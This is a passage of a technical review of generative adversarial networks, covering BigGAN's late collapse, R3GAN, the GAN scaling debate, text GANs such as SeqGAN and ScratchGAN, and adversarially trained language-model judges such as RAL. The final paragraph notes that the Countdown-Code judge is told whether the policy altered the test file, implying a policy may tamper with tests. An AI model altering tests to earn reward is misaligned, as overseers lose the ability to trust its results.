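1 / (1 + e^(f(y) − f(x)))

where f is its score. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) interprets this as the probability that the real sample is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. The discriminator raises the average logarithm of this number, and the generator lowers it.

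When both generated points are at A, one is paired with the real A and the other with the real B. The discriminator can already separate the second pair perfectly, so moving that generated point away from A doesn't raise the loss, and the loss falls when the point reaches B. Sun and colleagues proved that from any arrangement of the points there is a path to the correct arrangement along which the paired loss never rises. But the loss may stay constant along part of the path, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will follow it.

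They then trained small networks on two clusters of points. The original GAN spent a long time near a collapsed state, where the discriminator's output was about 1/3 on one cluster and 1 on the other, as in the two-outcome example. It eventually escaped, and the version with the paired loss escaped about three times faster.

The benefit on photographs depended on the network. Sun and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images and is lower for better generators. On CIFAR-10, the paired loss lowered FID from 49.1 to 33.8 for a plain network, but only from 28.1 to 27.2 with spectral normalisation. For a much narrower network with spectral normalisation, it lowered FID from 45.2 to 31.3. FID reflects both realism and variety, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from less collapse.

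The paired loss doesn't stop the generator and discriminator from circling. With one real and one generated point, as in the Dirac-GAN, it differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the gradients and the motion are the same. R3GAN, described in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), therefore needs both the paired loss to prevent missing modes and zero-centred gradient penalties to keep training stable.

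## Stabilising image GANs at scale, and what it costs

Remedies that work on small GANs can fail or have serious drawbacks on large ones. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) studied this with BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. BigGAN used spectral normalisation in both networks and two discriminator updates per generator update. It produced far better images than earlier GANs but collapsed late in training.

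### BigGAN's late collapse

The table gives results for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, with scores taken just before any collapse.

| Set-up | Inception score | FID | Iterations before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, batches of 256 | 52.52 | 18.65 | none in 1,000,000 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 76.85 | 12.39 | 732,000 |
| Layers also 50% wider | 92.98 | 9.54 | 295,000 |
| Three further changes to the generator | 99.31 | 8.51 | 165,000 |
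| Same changes, original width | 86.90 | 10.48 | 371,000 |

The better the pictures, the sooner the collapse came. Part of the reason is that the improved versions also learned faster. (BigGAN's best-known Inception score, 166.5, comes from a deeper version that draws its noise from a narrower range when sampling. This improves individual pictures but reduces variety.)

When a run collapsed, its samples went from their best to their worst within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues searched many statistics of the weights, gradients and losses for a warning sign. They found the three largest singular values of each weight matrix most informative. These values measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In a few of the generator's layers, typically including the first, they grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. The discriminator's values were noisier and jumped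 at the collapse rather than exploding. Collapse did not happen at any particular singular value.

They first tried to prevent the explosion in the generator by penalising or capping the largest singular value. The values stopped exploding, but training still collapsed. One run with such a penalty lasted 125,000 iterations, while a typical run without it lasted 200,000. The explosion is therefore better understood as a symptom than as the cause of the collapse.

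Constraining the discriminator prevented collapse but made the images worse. With the R1 gradient penalty at its usual strength of 10, training was stable, but the Inception score fell by 45%, to a maximum of 55. At a strength of 1, the weakest that reliably prevented collapse, the score still fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a layer's units during training, had a similar effect when applied to the discriminator's last layer. In one stable run with dropout, the score peaked at 70.

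Brock and colleagues also went back to copies of the networks saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse and continued training with one thing changed:

- Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were normally safe at the start of training.
- Lowering the generator's learning rate sometimes delayed collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the pictures stopped improving.
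- Lowering the discriminator's learning rate caused immediate collapse.
- Giving the discriminator more updates either did nothing or delayed collapse at the same cost as slowing the generator.
- With the generator frozen, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss fell slowly towards zero.
- With the discriminator frozen, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3.

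So the discriminator has to keep up with the generator, but helping it do so is not enough to stabilise training. The Wasserstein loss did not help either, since training with it was stable for only a few thousand iterations, even with gradient penalties.

Brock and colleagues eventually let the collapse happen and used a copy of the generator saved before it. This gave better pictures than any method that kept training stable. The approach works because the collapse comes late and is easy to recognise, but the collapse still limits how long the model can keep improving.

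### A discriminator that memorised its training images

The discriminator's loss approached zero before each collapse, which made Brock and colleagues suspect that it was memorising the training set. They tested discriminators that had not yet collapsed on ImageNet's training images and on validation images not used in training. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images, regardless of regularisation. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator does memorise, but did not consider this a fault, since it is meant to give the generator a useful signal rather than to generalise.

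A forum discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, contains two readings of the discriminator's 50% score on new photographs. One commenter says a coin flip would do as well, so the discriminator has learned nothing that applies to new photographs. The person who started the discussion finds 50% surprisingly high, because a discriminator that accepted only images it remembered would reject every new photograph and score close to 0%. One that recognised realistic pictures in general would score close to 100%. This person eventually explains the score by suggesting that the network's output is more or less arbitrary on anything unlike its training images or the generator's samples.

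The second reading uses the right baseline, because every validation image is a real photograph. A score of 50% therefore means that the discriminator rejected half of the real photographs it had not been trained on. On either reading, the discriminator had not learned a general test of realism. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the best discriminator compares an image's probability under the data with its probability under the generator. A trained BigGAN discriminator evidently does something else, yet it still helps train the generator to make good new pictures. Another commenter guesses that the generator keeps approaching individual training images and the discriminator keeps pushing it away, so the generator learns the space between them. Nobody in the discussion offers a test of this.

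Collapse was much less of a problem with more data. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, more than 200 times as many as ImageNet contains. These runs stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations without the heavy regularisation that ImageNet required. Doubling the width of the layers also lowered FID from 23.48 to 13.75, while the same extra capacity had not helped on ImageNet.

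Training may be more stable on JFT because the discriminator memorises less. At 2,048 images per iteration, 165,000 iterations cover ImageNet more than 250 times, whereas 500,000 iterations cover the JFT images only about 3.5 times. But Brock and colleagues report no accuracy test for the JFT discriminators, and their attempts to reduce memorisation on ImageNet, with dropout or a smaller discriminator, made the pictures worse. Although the greater stability is well supported, its cause remains uncertain.

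### Seven losses on equal budgets

Meanwhile, many papers had proposed new GAN losses, each with evidence that its loss beat the older ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven losses using nearly the same networks throughout. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each of four datasets, then trained the best combination in each case 50 more times from different starting weights. The table gives the average FID for four of the losses.

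| Loss | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN with weight clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the non-saturating loss. They also found that a worse loss can beat a better one with much more tuning, so a new method may look superior only because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

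The results suggest that no loss was best on every dataset, and that the choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice of loss. They do not show that all GAN losses are equal, as people sometimes summarise them. WGAN-GP had by far the best score on faces and the worst of all seven on digits. WGAN with clipping matched or beat the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, although good settings for one dataset carried over less well to others. The averages exclude outliers, many of them severe mode collapses or failed runs, so they are weak evidence of reliability. The study used small images and did not include spectral normalisation, zero-centred gradient penalties or the paired loss.

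### R3GAN: fewer tricks, two penalties

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that a good enough loss makes most of the field's tricks unnecessary. They prove that R3GAN, which combines the paired loss with R1 (on real images) and R2 (on generated ones), converges if training starts close enough to the solution.

They tested the parts of the loss on the task with 1,000 combinations of three digits, using small networks without normalisation layers.

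| Loss | Combinations produced | KL distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, with R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Original, with R1 only | training diverged | – |

Training with R1 alone failed, even though R1 is in theory enough for convergence near the solution. Varying its strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images and extremely steep around the generated ones. When the runs diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to memorisation of the real images. R2 limits the discriminator's slope around the generated images.

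They then took apart StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN best known for its pictures of faces. They removed ten features, including the minibatch statistic that encourages variety, the special scaling of learning rates, and the extra network that turns noise into a "style". On photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, with networks of similar size and equally long training, FID changed as follows:

| Version | FID |
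|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| With ten features removed | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| With wider, more efficient layers (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only 0.81 points of the improvement from 12.46 to 7.05, and the new networks account for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the networks. The digit experiment supports this, but the table doesn't test it, because no row combines the new networks with the old loss. The stripped-down StyleGAN2 also trained stably with R1 alone.

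After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with a single pass through the generator. EDM, a diffusion model (one that turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps), scored 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety that gives the share of real images resembling something the generator can produce, was 0.59. That is higher than the deeper BigGAN's 0.48 but slightly below the figure of about 0.63 that many diffusion models reach.

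The R1 penalty lowered BigGAN's Inception score by 20–45%, whereas R3GAN uses two such penalties and produces excellent pictures. The effect on quality probably depends on the rest of the design. BigGAN added the penalty to networks that already had spectral normalisation, and its generator used batch normalisation, which makes each sample's output depend on the others in its batch. Huang and colleagues designed R3GAN's networks around the penalties and left out normalisation layers, which they say often cripple training. They also avoid momentum and use a low learning rate, so R3GAN still depends on careful choices. It lacks the style controls that make StyleGAN2 useful for editing pictures, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on text-to-image generation or on ImageNet at higher resolutions.

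### Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

By 2022, diffusion models had replaced GANs in most large-scale image generation. The usual explanation is that GAN training is unstable. Dhariwal and Nichol, for example, wrote in 2021 that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, which makes them hard to scale.

The writer Gwern disputes this in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*. Gwern argues that GANs lost ground mainly because the people interested in scaling them moved on, and that instability results largely from training small models on small datasets. The main evidence is BigGAN's stability on JFT-300M. In 2020 Tensorfork, an informal group that included Gwern, also trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on about 110 million mixed images, and neither diverged. Gwern asked researchers for examples of GANs that had failed at this scale and received none.

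The Tensorfork runs are weak evidence. StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", and the BigGAN run had a bug and stopped far from convergence. BigGAN collapsed on ImageNet only after it had learned to make good pictures, so a run that never gets that far can't rule out collapse. The JFT result is much stronger evidence, but mainly about the effect of more data.

Making the model larger can have the opposite effect. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapted StyleGAN2 to generate pictures from captions, using a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. Simply making the model 5.7 times larger made training unstable and worsened FID from 29.91 to 34.07. This happened even though data was plentiful. Each run used about 26 million images, a small fraction of the collection, so the discriminator can hardly have memorised it.

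Kang and colleagues then redesigned the model step by step. Ordinary attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other, often made training collapse, possibly because their slope has no limit. A version based on distances worked. They also added filters that adapt to the caption, losses at several resolutions, and feedback from image models trained beforehand. The result, GigaGAN, has a billion parameters:

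| | GigaGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FID on captioned photographs | 9.09 | 9.62 |
| Time per picture | 0.13 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Training, in days on one A100 chip | 4,783 | 6,250 |

GigaGAN shows that large GANs can be trained despite their instability, and without unusual expense. But it took a long list of changes to train, so it also supports the view that GANs are hard to scale. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its images were less realistic than those of DALL·E 2, a leading diffusion model of the time, and followed captions less closely, even though GigaGAN had the better FID.

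In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) built GANs from transformers, the type of network used in language models, and trained them with R3GAN's loss. Larger versions often diverged with settings that worked for smaller ones, because each update changed a wider network's output more. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width fixed this. FID then fell by about 27% with each doubling of computing power, and the largest model reached 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

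Their next model, described in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), scored 1.56 in one step. The best one-step diffusion or flow model in their comparison scored 1.72, and the best model using hundreds of steps scored 1.13. They kept the discriminator small and no longer needed to lower the generator's learning rate as the generator grew, so the learning-rate rule may be specific to the earlier design.

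In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GAN training "simply diverges" with a standard transformer. They attribute this to the GAN loss, which requires the right overall distribution of pictures but, unlike the losses of other generative models, doesn't specify which noise input should become which picture, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good assignments. To prevent this, they penalise the distance between each noise input and the picture made from it, and relax the penalty during training. If the penalty is too strong, the generator returns its input unchanged.

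Gwern is therefore right that nobody had shown that GANs couldn't scale when the field moved on, and the recent results suggest it was premature to conclude that they couldn't. But the claim that scale itself removes instability is too strong, because although more data made BigGAN stable, larger networks repeatedly needed new settings or designs. Hyun and colleagues note that diffusion transformers, by contrast, can use the same settings at every size. That would have been a good reason for a laboratory planning an expensive training run to choose diffusion, even if a GAN could have done as well.

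### Where adversarial losses survive

In 2025 and 2026, many systems used a discriminator as one part of a larger training objective. The main example is distillation of diffusion models, where a faster model is trained to reach a similar result to a slow one in one or a few steps. Matching the slow model's output point by point tends to give blurry pictures, so, as Lin and colleagues note, many of the best few-step models still use adversarial training for final refinement. *TwinFlow* (2025) likewise reports that few-step methods struggle to produce high-quality pictures in a single step without a GAN loss. It proposes a replacement without a discriminator, because the GAN loss makes training much more complicated.

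Work on diffusion models has also adopted R3GAN's recipe. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss and gradient penalty to train a faster sampling procedure. *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) adds a relativistic loss and zero-centred penalties to a diffusion model that predicts PET scans from MRI scans.

Adversarial training is also established in audio codecs, which compress sound into a short sequence of tokens and reconstruct it. Chung, Chen and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Codec*, trace the combination of compression and adversarial training to two earlier codecs, SoundStream and EnCodec. Their starting codec objective combines an adversarial loss with direct measures of error in the waveform and its frequencies. Language models that generate speech are trained on the resulting tokens.

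In codecs and in the medical model, another loss guides the generator towards roughly the right output, and the discriminator mainly improves realism. This probably makes the adversarial part easier to control, since the generator can't move far from the target without increasing the other loss. But combining the losses doesn't guarantee a benefit. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from using R3GAN's loss with a direct reconstruction loss to fill gaps in time series. Stability problems also remain. According to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), the method of Lin and colleagues becomes increasingly unstable as the steps between noise and image get smaller.

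## Why GANs did badly on text

Pictures and sound are made of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, and the GANs described so far depend on this. The discriminator's gradient shows which way to change each pixel, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to follow it. Text, however, is made of words from a fixed list. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a "slight change" to a word usually corresponds to no other word in the vocabulary.

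Backpropagation fails at the step where the generator draws a word at random from its probabilities. A tiny change in the probabilities almost always leaves the drawn word unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a completely different one. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so no useful gradient reaches the generator. Goodfellow listed it as a basic restriction of GANs that the generator can't output discrete variables.

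Researchers tried two ways to get gradients past the random draw of words. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, so the generator outputs a blend of words. Gradients can then flow, but they are biased because finished text contains whole words rather than blends. The more common approach was policy gradients, with the discriminator's score as the reward. These gradients are unbiased but very noisy. The discriminator's gradient for a 64 × 64-pixel colour picture supplies 12,288 numbers, while its score for a finished sentence is a single number. A vocabulary of 5,700 words allows about 10⁷⁵ sentences of 20 words.

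Researchers tried GANs on text because they suspected a fault in likelihood training, the usual method. It teaches a language model to predict the next word of a real text from the real words before it. When the model writes, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A GAN's generator trains on its own output, so it should not have the problem.

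### SeqGAN

SeqGAN was the first widely followed text GAN. Training goes like this:

1. Train the generator by next-word prediction on real sequences until it stops improving.
2. Generate sequences with it, and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Generate a new sequence. After each word, let the generator finish the sequence several times, score every finished version with the discriminator, and average the scores. The average is that word's reward.
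4. Update the generator with a policy gradient, using these rewards.
5. Generate fresh sequences, retrain the discriminator on them and an equal number of real ones, and go back to step 3.

Step 3 samples completions because the discriminator can score only finished sequences, while training the generator requires knowing which words helped. This sampling takes a lot of computation. With ten completions for every word but the last, a single 20-word sequence requires 190 completions.

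Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. A network with fixed random weights, the "oracle", produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. They scored each model by the average negative log-probability the oracle assigned to its output (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74, and a model trained by likelihood scored 9.04. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 20 poems from SeqGAN, 20 from a likelihood-trained model, and 20 real poems. The experts thought 54% of SeqGAN's poems were written by people, compared with 42% of the likelihood-trained model's and 60% of the real ones.

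But training was fragile. When the generator made many updates for each update of the discriminator, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Cutting the pretraining to 20 passes through the data, far short of convergence, made progress slow and unstable. The generator's output was then so close to random that the discriminator confidently rejected nearly all of it, and nearly every word got the same low reward. An overconfident discriminator causes the same problem for image generators.

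### Quality against diversity

Several successors soon reported better scores than SeqGAN. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the comparisons behind these reports were flawed. The argument depends on sampling temperature, which anyone can change after training. The model divides its raw scores for the possible next words by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the third word is always a mistake, the share of 20-word sentences without a mistake rises from 12% to 64%. Lowering the temperature also reduces variety, and near zero the model writes the same sentence every time.

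Here are the published scores on the oracle test, with likelihood training at three temperatures:

| Model | Score under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The test measures only quality, so it can't detect mode collapse, and the model that scores best on it repeats a single sequence. BLEU, the usual measure on real text, has the same defect. It counts how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in reference texts, so a model that produces the same good sentence every time can get a perfect score.

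Some later comparisons added self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's sentences resemble each other, but they tested each model at only one temperature. Typically one model then had better quality and another had more variety, so nobody could tell which was better overall.

Caccia and colleagues instead generated text at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve. Likelihood training beat every GAN trained with policy gradients along the whole curve, both on the oracle's data and on news sentences. Cooperative training, an adversarial-style method that avoids policy gradients, matched likelihood training on the oracle's data. On the news sentences, LeakGAN had a BLEU score of 0.27 and a self-BLEU of 0.51. Likelihood training at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, so its text was both higher in quality and more diverse. The comparison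 was also fair to the GANs. Caccia and colleagues built their own, combining improvements from several papers, and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as they tried for the likelihood model.

Caccia and colleagues also found out why GANs had looked good. The entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its randomness, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. So a GAN sampled at a temperature of 1 behaves somewhat like an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature. Earlier papers had sampled the ordinary model only at 1, and they credited the discriminator with an improvement they could have gotten by lowering the temperature. Caccia and colleagues left open whether adversarial training did anything useful besides lowering the entropy.

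Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018). They tried 100 random configurations of each model and retrained the best one seven times. No GAN convincingly beat the language model, but the language model did not convincingly beat the simplest version of SeqGAN either. Human raters gave that version 3.49 out of 5 and the language model 3.37, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The language model scored better on a Fréchet distance between features of real and generated sentences, a measure similar to FID for images. The best GAN results on this measure came from the lowest generator learning rate, which amounted to no adversarial training.

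Two of their GANs passed word probabilities directly to the discriminator, which kept the gradient. These two did much worse, with outputs such as "a little girl is wearing dogss", but they also had no pretraining, so passing probabilities may not be the cause. BLEU scores barely reflected the poor quality. One of the two GANs scored 0.197, close to the language model's 0.204, but its human rating was 1.4, compared with 3.37 for the language model.

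Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, estimated the probabilities that GANs assign to text and found that GANs did substantially worse than the best language models on the usual measures. This test favours likelihood training, which directly optimises the probability a model assigns to real text. The BLEU and self-BLEU curves for news sentences are stronger evidence because neither measure uses that probability, although the curves for the oracle's data do use it to measure diversity. Exposure bias may well be real, but on these tasks it did less harm than adversarial training with a noisy reward.

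### ScratchGAN: no pretraining

If the best text GANs hardly moved from their pretrained starting point, we can learn little from their results about what adversarial training can do alone. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues therefore removed the pretraining in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019). Their model, ScratchGAN, uses fixed pretrained word vectors, but everything else starts from random weights, and the generator learns to write only from the discriminator's scores.

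SeqGAN fails with too little pretraining because a sentence of random words earns the lowest score whichever words it contains. ScratchGAN's discriminator reads from left to right and scores the text after every word, so the generator gets a dense reward, one per word. If D is the discriminator's probability that the text so far is real, the reward is 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Each word is credited with its own reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones. The generator can therefore learn from a sentence that begins well and ends badly, without needing sampled completions.

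Large batches of 512 or 768 sentences reduce the noise. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 512 sentences give an estimate almost three times as precise as 64. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added ScratchGAN's features one at a time, the larger batch gave the biggest improvement. Regularising the discriminator also helped a lot by keeping it from memorising the training sentences.

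Together these changes made training stable. None of 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or suffered mode collapse. The Fréchet distance on news sentences was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining.

Whether ScratchGAN wrote better text than a model trained by likelihood depends on the measure. ScratchGAN did slightly better on the Fréchet distance, but that comparison is biased towards it, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used the distance to choose which saved copy of ScratchGAN to keep, and used perplexity to choose the likelihood model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. It was 42 for likelihood training and 154 for ScratchGAN, but this comparison is biased towards the likelihood model. ScratchGAN's samples had many local errors ("Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game").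 ScratchGAN mostly solved the problem of stability, but the quality of the text was a separate problem.

Several of the paper's failed attempts were standard remedies for image GANs. A Wasserstein loss didn't work, and neither did five discriminator updates per generator update. Training against past versions of the generator and discriminator made no difference. On small datasets the discriminator quickly overfitted. Unequal learning rates did carry over to text, since the best configuration for news sentences used a discriminator learning rate almost 100 times the generator's.

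*InitialGAN* (2022) reported the first text GAN to beat likelihood training without any pretraining. It also notes that better rewards can't make GANs practical to train on large datasets, because a GAN has to write its sentences one word at a time during training, while likelihood training can process all the words of a real sentence in parallel.

### Starting from pretrained models

By 2020, researchers could start both the generator and the discriminator from networks already trained on large amounts of text. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, used the 60-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model, for both. Even with pretraining, the GAN with ordinary sampling scored 36.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written news summaries, well below the 40.4 of likelihood training.

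A long text sampled at a temperature of 1 almost always includes some very unlikely words, and a discriminator trained on such texts learns to detect them. When Scialom and colleagues tested the discriminator on the generator's most probable summaries instead, it rated them 76% likely to be human on average, compared with 79% for real human summaries. The reward was therefore least informative for these high-probability texts, which are close to what a summarising system would actually output.

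Their solution was to train both players on samples drawn at a low temperature. They weighted each sample by the ratio of its ordinary probability to its low-temperature probability to keep the average gradient correct. At a temperature of 0.2, the summary score rose to 40.7, slightly above the score for likelihood training. With BART, a larger pretrained model, human judges rated the GAN's questions about a passage as more fluent than those from likelihood training (4.36 against 3.80 out of 5), though slightly less answerable.

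*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) paired GPT-2 as the generator with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, as the discriminator, and changed the training in three ways. PPO limits how far each update can move the generator. The discriminator compares a human text with a generated one for the same prompt, much like the paired loss for images. Human texts, which receive a fixed reward, make up 30% of the generator's training examples at first, and this share declines over time. The table shows how perplexity changed when each part was removed, on a task that asks for a sentence containing three given words.

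| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 |
| Discriminator that scores one text at a time | 17.3 |
| No PPO | 111.1 (diverged) |
| No human texts for the generator | 132.6 |
| SeqGAN with pretrained models | 140.4 (diverged) |

Human judges preferred TextGAIL to likelihood training by 60% to 35% on this task, and by 61% to 23% on writing the last sentence of a story. They had no significant preference between the two on image captions and news sentences written without a prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prompt makes classification easier for the discriminator, because it can check whether the text fits the prompt. Their discriminator had learned something about content, since it picked the sensible ending to a short story 79% of the time, while one without pretraining did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

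TextGAIL is the best evidence from this period that adversarial training could improve a good language model, but its training was not purely adversarial. As the paper acknowledges, rewarding the generator for human texts is much like mixing in likelihood training, and the method failed without that reward.

### What changed after 2021

The text GANs up to 2021 were small by later standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters in the experiments above. A modern pretrained model produces some good answers and some bad ones from the start, so its rewards differ and it can learn from them. A judge built on such a model can assess an answer's content, while SeqGAN's discriminator relied mostly on word patterns. Policy-gradient methods have also improved, and GRPO doesn't need SeqGAN's sampled completions. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues,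 2026) combines all of these improvements in a method with the same basic structure as TextGAIL.

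## Language-model judges trained against the model they grade

Since 2025, several research groups have rebuilt the text GAN with large pretrained models in both roles. A judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, and its score is the policy's reward. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, each with a reference answer from a person or a stronger model.
2. Let the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, often after some written reasoning.
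3. Score the answers with the judge, and update the policy with GRPO.
4. Train the judge to separate the new answers from the references, and start again.

In most of these methods, the judge receives only the final answer, so the reference answers don't need to include reasoning. The policy has to learn its own way of reasoning towards a convincing answer.

Five methods show the range of designs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, GPT-5-Chat, from its written answers alone. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, which uses a single model as both the judge and the model it grades. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to grade the reasoning in slices of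 about 320 tokens, and adds the judge's score to a check of the final answer. VARL, from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the judge's score by a verifier's result. Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), from Bou and colleagues, uses a separate judge as its only source of reward.

| Method | Judge | Other supervision | Stabilisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Copy of the policy with a scoring head, trained on pairs of answers | Supervised training on the teacher's answers at the start | Warm-up of both models, KL penalty |
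| RARO | The policy itself, which reasons and then picks the reference from a pair or declares a tie | None | Replay buffer, tie option, KL penalty |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Model of the policy's size or smaller, which accepts or rejects each slice | Exact-match check, reference reasoning, labels from a stronger model | Judge fine-tuned first, then rewarded for agreeing with the final check |
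| VARL | Copy of the policy with a classification head | Verifier | Judge warm-up, accuracy gate, replay buffer, verifier gating, KL penalty on one task |
| RAL | Separate model, up to about 19 times the policy's size | None | Accuracy gate, KL penalty; replay buffer and averaged judge weights in one study |

### A judge in place of a verifier

RAL's judge outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The reward is D, the probability the judge gives to A. Answers in the wrong format receive zero reward and are not used to train the judge.

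Bou and colleagues tested this reward on three tasks where a program can check the answers, but they used the program only for evaluation. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it writes a Python expression that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. In the third, it works out a molecule's formula from a SMILES string, a text code for the molecule's structure. The table gives held-out scores, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

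| Task and policy size | Verifiable reward | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, larger judge | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.945 |

The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, and a readable but wrong submission earns 0.2, so 0.878 corresponds to about 85% of puzzles solved. Training with the larger judges matched training with the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, with margins of error of about 0.02. The judge-based runs took longer to match the verifier-based ones, but on the third task accuracy rose faster with the 32B judge than with the verifier.

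The best-response formula from the first section shows how a judge can do as well as a verifier. Suppose a question has one right answer, which is always the reference answer, and the policy gives it with probability q. The best judge outputs 1/(1 + q) on the right answer and 0 on every wrong one. GRPO, as RAL uses it, rescales the rewards within each group, so rewards of 1/(1 + q) and 0 produce the same update as a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0.

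The judge can't distinguish a correct generated answer from the reference, so its accuracy at telling generated answers from references is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of generated answers that are correct. Accuracy therefore falls towards a half as the policy improves, even though the reward is as useful as before. In the multiplication runs, for example, the judge's accuracy approached chance while its scores still tracked the size of the policy's errors.

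An imperfect judge can be better than a verifier. When every answer in a group is wrong, the policy learns nothing from a verifier, but it can still learn from a judge that scores near misses slightly higher. Bou and colleagues suggest this explains RAL's lead on molecular formulas, where the policy started with low accuracy, and they did find usable reward differences in many more groups. But supervised training on the same references did much better than either form of reinforcement learning on this task, so the lead has little practical value.

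The claim that reference answers alone are enough also needs qualifying, because the judge's prompt in Countdown-Code lists the rules for a valid solution and states whether the policy altered the test file. The experiment shows that a pretrained judge can learn to apply a standard stated in its prompt, which is easier than inferring one from examples.

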